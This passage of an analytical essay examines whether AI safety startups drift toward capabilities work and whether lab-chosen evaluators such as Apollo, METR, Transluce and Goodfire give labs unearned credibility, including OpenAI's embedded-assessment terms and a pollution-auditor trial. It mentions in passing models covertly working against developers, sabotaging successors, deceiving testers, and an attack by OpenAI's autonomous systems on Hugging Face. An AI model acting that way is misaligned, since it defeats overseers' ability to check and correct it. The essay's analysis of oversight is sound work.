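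Goodfire's chief scientist set conditions on using the method, saying that any solution would need extensive testing "before being allowed anywhere near a frontier training run". One possible solution is to use fast interpretability tools in training and keep different, slower ones for the final test, though he concedes that the tools may share assumptions and so fail together. In discussion with critics, he also committed the company to not working on self-improving superintelligence.

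He thought the leading labs were highly unlikely to become main customers. There are few of them, and each would want exclusive use, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. A lab paying that much would have a strong incentive to develop the technique itself. The two sides would also struggle to combine their systems without revealing trade secrets. But he declined to rule the labs out. Goodfire might sell them monitoring tools, or want them to use a training method if it found one that met its conditions. He also thought it could make sense to sell techniques that helped alignment while making models slightly more capable, such as those that reduce hallucinations.

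His main critic welcomed the commitment but predicted that, after some initial partnership, a frontier lab would buy the company, as labs had bought other machine learning startups. The critic couldn't see how else investors would earn back a valuation of more than a billion dollars. Others thought the money might come from scientific discoveries or from customers who train their own models. Defenders had also expected labs to find training on internals too much trouble, but another participant estimated that adding a probe's score to the later stages of training would take a few days.

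Within nine months of the funding round, OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the talks concerned a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

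The critic had correctly predicted that a leading lab would consider buying the company, although no sale took place. The chief scientist's reasons for thinking that labs make poor customers don't apply to a lab that buys the whole company. Such a lab gets exclusive use, has no supplier to cut out and can freely share its secrets with the company. The reported price was also more than four times the February valuation, which would give investors and any staff who own shares a strong reason to favour a sale.

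This doesn't establish that Goodfire drifted toward capabilities. OpenAI was looking for the causes of security failures, which is close to an interpretability company's core work. The talks also aren't evidence that Goodfire changed its research or dropped its conditions, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced evaluation work that month, not training. If a frontier lab trained its models with Goodfire's methods before anyone had found a way to keep an independent check, that would be better evidence of drift.

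### Counting the companies that drift

Another reader of BlueDot's essay claimed that safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". The reply was that there are too few examples to establish a pattern, and that the kind of failure seen in the strongest example, Anthropic, may be specific to companies that train frontier models. This is a fair answer to "almost inevitably", but it is in tension with the essay's admission that many safety startups will drift. The shortage of known examples is also weak evidence of safety, because most of the companies are only a few years old.

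The reply is also based on the balance of funding. By some estimates, the world spends about 250 times as much on capabilities as on safety, so finding approaches that might do a lot of good matters more than avoiding every approach that might do harm. The arithmetic supports this argument for small companies, because an extra $10 million increases safety spending by a proportion 250 times larger than it would increase capabilities spending. Funders could then tolerate several small companies that drift toward capabilities for each one that succeeds. The argument fails for a company that grows enormously because it has drifted, as critics say Anthropic did, since it can bring thousands of times as much money into capabilities as the original investment in it for safety.

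A safety organization can drift toward capabilities even if it wasn't founded as a business. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to safety, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, which gives this history as a counter-argument to its own case, adds that roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024. But the departures and the change to the mission statement came after OpenAI had taken on investors, so revenue could still be to blame.

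Former staff of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize in 2025 to build training environments for AI agents, with the eventual aim of automating all work. One activist publicly called a founder a sellout and a traitor, which others in the same community thought unreasonable. The founders moved toward capabilities, but Epoch itself remained a research organisation, and customers had not pulled it into the business. The founders had spent years studying how fast AI was improving, then started a company that stood to profit if AI kept improving. That fits the theory that an unusual forecast is a commercial advantage.

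Even this may not be a betrayal. One of Mechanize's founders has argued that the case for slowing AI down rests on doubtful assumptions, and so may never have shared the purpose that critics accuse the company of abandoning. Mechanize also doesn't present itself as a safety company, so while it is relevant to a study of where people from safety-minded organisations end up, it isn't an example of a safety startup that drifted toward capabilities.

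To estimate how often safety companies drift toward capabilities work, researchers would need to start from lists made when the companies were young, such as a startup incubator's intake or a safety-minded venture fund's portfolio. Lists made from memory overrepresent famous failures. Three known cases of drift could be three out of four companies or three out of 60, which would justify opposite advice to a founder. The lists would have to include companies that later closed. Researchers would also need each company's stated purpose from its first year, since founders can later redescribe it to match what they ended up selling.

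The researchers would then record each company's products, main customers and research every year. They would distinguish shifts towards capabilities from shifts to unrelated business or better safety plans, and from acquisitions. They would also need to follow nonprofits founded at the same time, because if 30% of companies and 30% of nonprofits drifted towards capabilities, there would be little evidence that revenue caused the drift. Some of this information is hard to get, because private companies seldom publish their customer lists and former staff may have signed agreements not to criticise their employer. Goodfire's standard paperwork once included such a clause, which its chief scientist says the company has since removed.

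Neither side has produced a count like this, and a small one would leave the rate of drift very uncertain. If three of ten companies had drifted, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 7% to 65%. The count would also have to weight companies by size, because dozens of small firms that kept to their purpose might not make up for one that became a frontier lab.

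## Whether working for AI labs lends them unearned credibility

A company whose tests work, and which never drifts toward capabilities, can still do harm if its name makes an AI lab look safer than it is. This charge falls mainly on companies that sell evaluations and audits, because their work ends in a judgement about the lab. It has four steps:

1. A lab chooses its evaluator.
2. The evaluator needs the lab's money, access or goodwill.
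3. The evaluator therefore softens or withholds criticism.
4. The public takes the evaluator's presence as assurance that the lab is safe.

An evaluator can give false assurance without lying, by testing a narrower question than the one that matters or by leaving out an awkward paragraph. Even an evaluator that withholds nothing can give false assurance if readers take its report on one risk as a general pass. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", but someone who hears only that the institute tested a model won't see that warning.

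Labs hope to gain trust by working with outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives fostering trust as one reason for inviting outsiders to test its models. That is fine if the testers are free to report what they find.

### Four kinds of dependence

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in fees or in credits for using its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rule prevents a lab from buying a particular verdict, but it doesn't cover whether the lab hires the assessor again. A firm that earns 60% of its income from one lab has to worry about renewal even if every fee so far came without conditions.

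An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still needs the lab's permission to study an unreleased model. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that assessors needed its written approval before publishing and had to keep the contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models confidential. After one such review, the nonprofit evaluator METR kept all its conclusions but removed a comparison with an unpublished draft of an OpenAI paper. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI followed up on one of METR's recommendations. METR disclosed the cut, which was small but removed evidence about how the lab responds to criticism.

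Labs and evaluators hire from the same small group of people. METR's chief executive, for example, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab has a reason not to embarrass it, and one who used to work there may share its blind spots.

In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose software helps companies test AI applications for security flaws and also works on models from OpenAI's competitors. Promptfoo's tests may be as accurate as before, and customers who run them themselves can inspect the results. But OpenAI now controls the firm's budget and priorities, so Promptfoo's opinion of an OpenAI model is no longer independent evidence. The hope of being bought can also influence a firm long before any lab makes an offer.

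### The case against evaluators

In March 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued that evaluation organisations do more harm than good. The adviser claimed that evaluations achieve little without regulation, that they put the burden of proof on the wrong people, and that the organisations aren't independent of the labs.

On regulation, the adviser pointed out that a worrying test result reduces risk only if somebody has to act on it, and knew of no case where an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed a model. Opponents replied that relevant laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that evaluators helped bring them about. This answers the claim that there is no regulation, but a law can require a company to publish its safety plans without stopping it from releasing a dangerous model.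 Some evaluations have changed what labs do without being legally required to. OpenAI says that reviewers' advice changed how it tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. The adviser, however, was asking for changes to release decisions rather than to tests.

Opponents also argued that regulation is easier to pass when evaluators are already at work, since lawmakers only have to make an existing practice compulsory. The adviser thinks evaluations instead divert money and talented people from campaigning for laws. Both effects could be real, and neither side measured them.

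Because experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, the adviser thinks the burden of proof should be on labs to show that their work is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let labs continue until somebody proves that a particular model is dangerous. The reply is that evaluators didn't create this arrangement. Where no law restricts a technology, the public already has to persuade legislators to act. US drug makers didn't have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker rules. The reply is right about where the burden came from, but a steady supply of evaluations could still make the present arrangement look adequate.

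The claim about independence bears most directly on credibility. Labs decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive once declined to describe the organisation's early work as "providing meaningful oversight", partly because METR had no formal right to alert anyone to its concerns. Unnamed insiders told the adviser that they would lose access if they criticised labs in public. Anonymous testimony is weak evidence, but people who fear losing access could hardly speak on the record.

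Some evaluators publish unwelcome findings. In November 2026 METR reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and the report alarmed many people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Readers still can't tell from a published report what evaluators leave out.

Opponents defended the movement of staff between labs and evaluators by comparing it to finance, where regulators hire from banks because few other people understand the business. They thought critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of relying on guilt by association. The adviser also has an interest in the argument, having recommended that donors who agree consider funding ControlAI.

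The adviser's main targets were Apollo Research (a company), METR (a nonprofit) and the AI Security Institute (part of a government). If all three hold back for fear of losing access, the profit motive can't be the main cause. Payment and ownership are commercial problems, but concerns about access and careers affect everyone who evaluates a lab with its permission. Nonprofits also have donors to consider, and one of Apollo's early funders had previously given money to OpenAI. A safety startup is therefore more exposed to these pressures than a nonprofit, but becoming a nonprofit would solve only part of the problem.

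### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a lab with access to its internal systems. Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor while only the lab's staff are using it, and many risks depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo says tests of a finished model could not have caught the cause of the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

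After details of that attack became public, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", as Anthropic had promised. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Legal form | What it examines | What it may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and some staff |
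| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| METR | Nonprofit | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

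Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI generally offers to pay every assessor, but Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. METR also takes no payment from labs for evaluations, but it has used free computing credits. Apollo and Goodfire, by contrast, are companies that sell products.

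OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the organisation under assessment, so Transluce has no outside body to appeal to. Transluce does have the right to tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

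OpenAI's rules for the programme also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which delay moves between an assessor and the lab. A period of a few weeks would hardly affect anyone's career plans, but two years might deter good people from becoming assessors. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will see trade secrets, but they also let OpenAI influence who assesses it.

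The publication rules matter most for credibility. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Apollo considers the most important models to examine before release. If Transluce catches one of those models deceiving its testers, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

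Apollo plans two public reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't verify it from records, Apollo has to leave it out. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

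*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a model is unsafe to keep training, because the public debate may be over by the time the finding is published.

These terms are still clearly better than the 2025 contracts, which let OpenAI approve publications and keep the terms secret. The right to describe restrictions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", helps readers judge how much a favourable report is worth.

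The assessors' access also falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

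Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because it is voluntary and all four choices are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He is most doubtful about Goodfire. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models' safety, and he thinks this looks much like contract work. OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire, which reportedly turned it down. Goodfire's work may well be useful, but it is mostly help for OpenAI, so calling it an independent assessment gives OpenAI unearned credit for outside scrutiny.

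By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo was willing to criticise a lab it depended on for access, which counts against the idea that dependent evaluators stay quiet. But OpenAI could benefit from the November announcement months before anyone could read a finding. If Apollo eventually reports that it couldn't tell whether the models were safe, fewer people may notice that than noticed the announcement.

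Assessors also need employees to speak frankly. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers deny wrongdoing and say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them after investigating a serious breach of trust, and that the decision was unrelated to their safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who saw colleagues fired have a reason to say little to outsiders.

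### A trial with pollution auditors

The best direct evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. In the control group, factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the 233 factories in the treatment group, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

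- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

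The trial is strong evidence that choosing and paying one's own auditor can corrupt the audit results. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them largely together. Random assignment and central payment might have achieved much less without the engineers who checked the readings.

AI evaluation differs from Gujarat's pollution audits in several ways. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for deception by an AI model and no reliable way to measure it a second time. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise in different things. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish factories, which gave them a reason to cut pollution once the audit reports became accurate.

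The auditors' motives differ too. METR and Transluce don't take fees from labs, and their donors and staff care about the organizations' reputation for honesty, so it would be wrong to assume that they misreport as often as Gujarat's auditors did. But labs can usually refuse to let an evaluator in, while the law required Gujarat's factories to accept audits. The trial changed who chose and paid the auditors, but it didn't have to solve the problem of access.

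### Remedies

If all labs paid into a pooled fund that an independent body used to hire evaluators, the evaluators would lose most of their financial dependence on the labs they evaluate. No lab could then punish a critical report by withholding the next fee. The independent body would need its own protection, since labs might try to pressure it instead.

Random assignment would take away the lab's choice of evaluator. With four equally qualified evaluators, each would have a one in four chance of being assigned to a lab's next job, whatever it had written about that lab before. The shortage of evaluators makes this harder than in Gujarat. Goodfire studies models' internals and METR studies their behaviour, so a lottery between them would sometimes send the wrong specialist. A lottery would need several qualified organisations in each speciality.

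Neither measure would help much if labs could still decide what evaluators see. A legal right of access would address the dependence on labs that companies, nonprofits and government institutes share. Amodei's proposed legislation, which would place evaluators inside labs, is a step toward this. The law would have to specify which models, records and staff evaluators can reach, or a lab could comply by showing them one part of one model's training. It would also need security rules, because giving more people access to a model creates more ways to steal it.

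Publication rights don't make an evaluator less dependent on a lab, but they make it harder for the lab to hide the effects of that dependence. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would let readers compare its freedom with that of other evaluators. The right to mention a redaction is valuable, but a reader who learns that OpenAI removed something still doesn't know whether it was a trade secret or the most important evidence.

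Refusing lab money, as METR and Transluce do, requires no new law. It removes evaluators' dependence on payment from labs but makes them rely more on donors, who may have their own ties to the industry. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has accepted donations from lab employees below executive level. A startup whose main customers are labs can't refuse their money without giving up its business. It could sell to banks or insurers instead and assess labs for free, if the other work paid enough.

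A rule similar to a cooling-off period for job moves could apply to the sale of an evaluator. The evaluator could promise not to sell itself to any lab it has assessed in, say, the past three years. Investors would probably dislike this because it would rule out some of the most likely buyers, but those are also the buyers the evaluator has the most reason to please.
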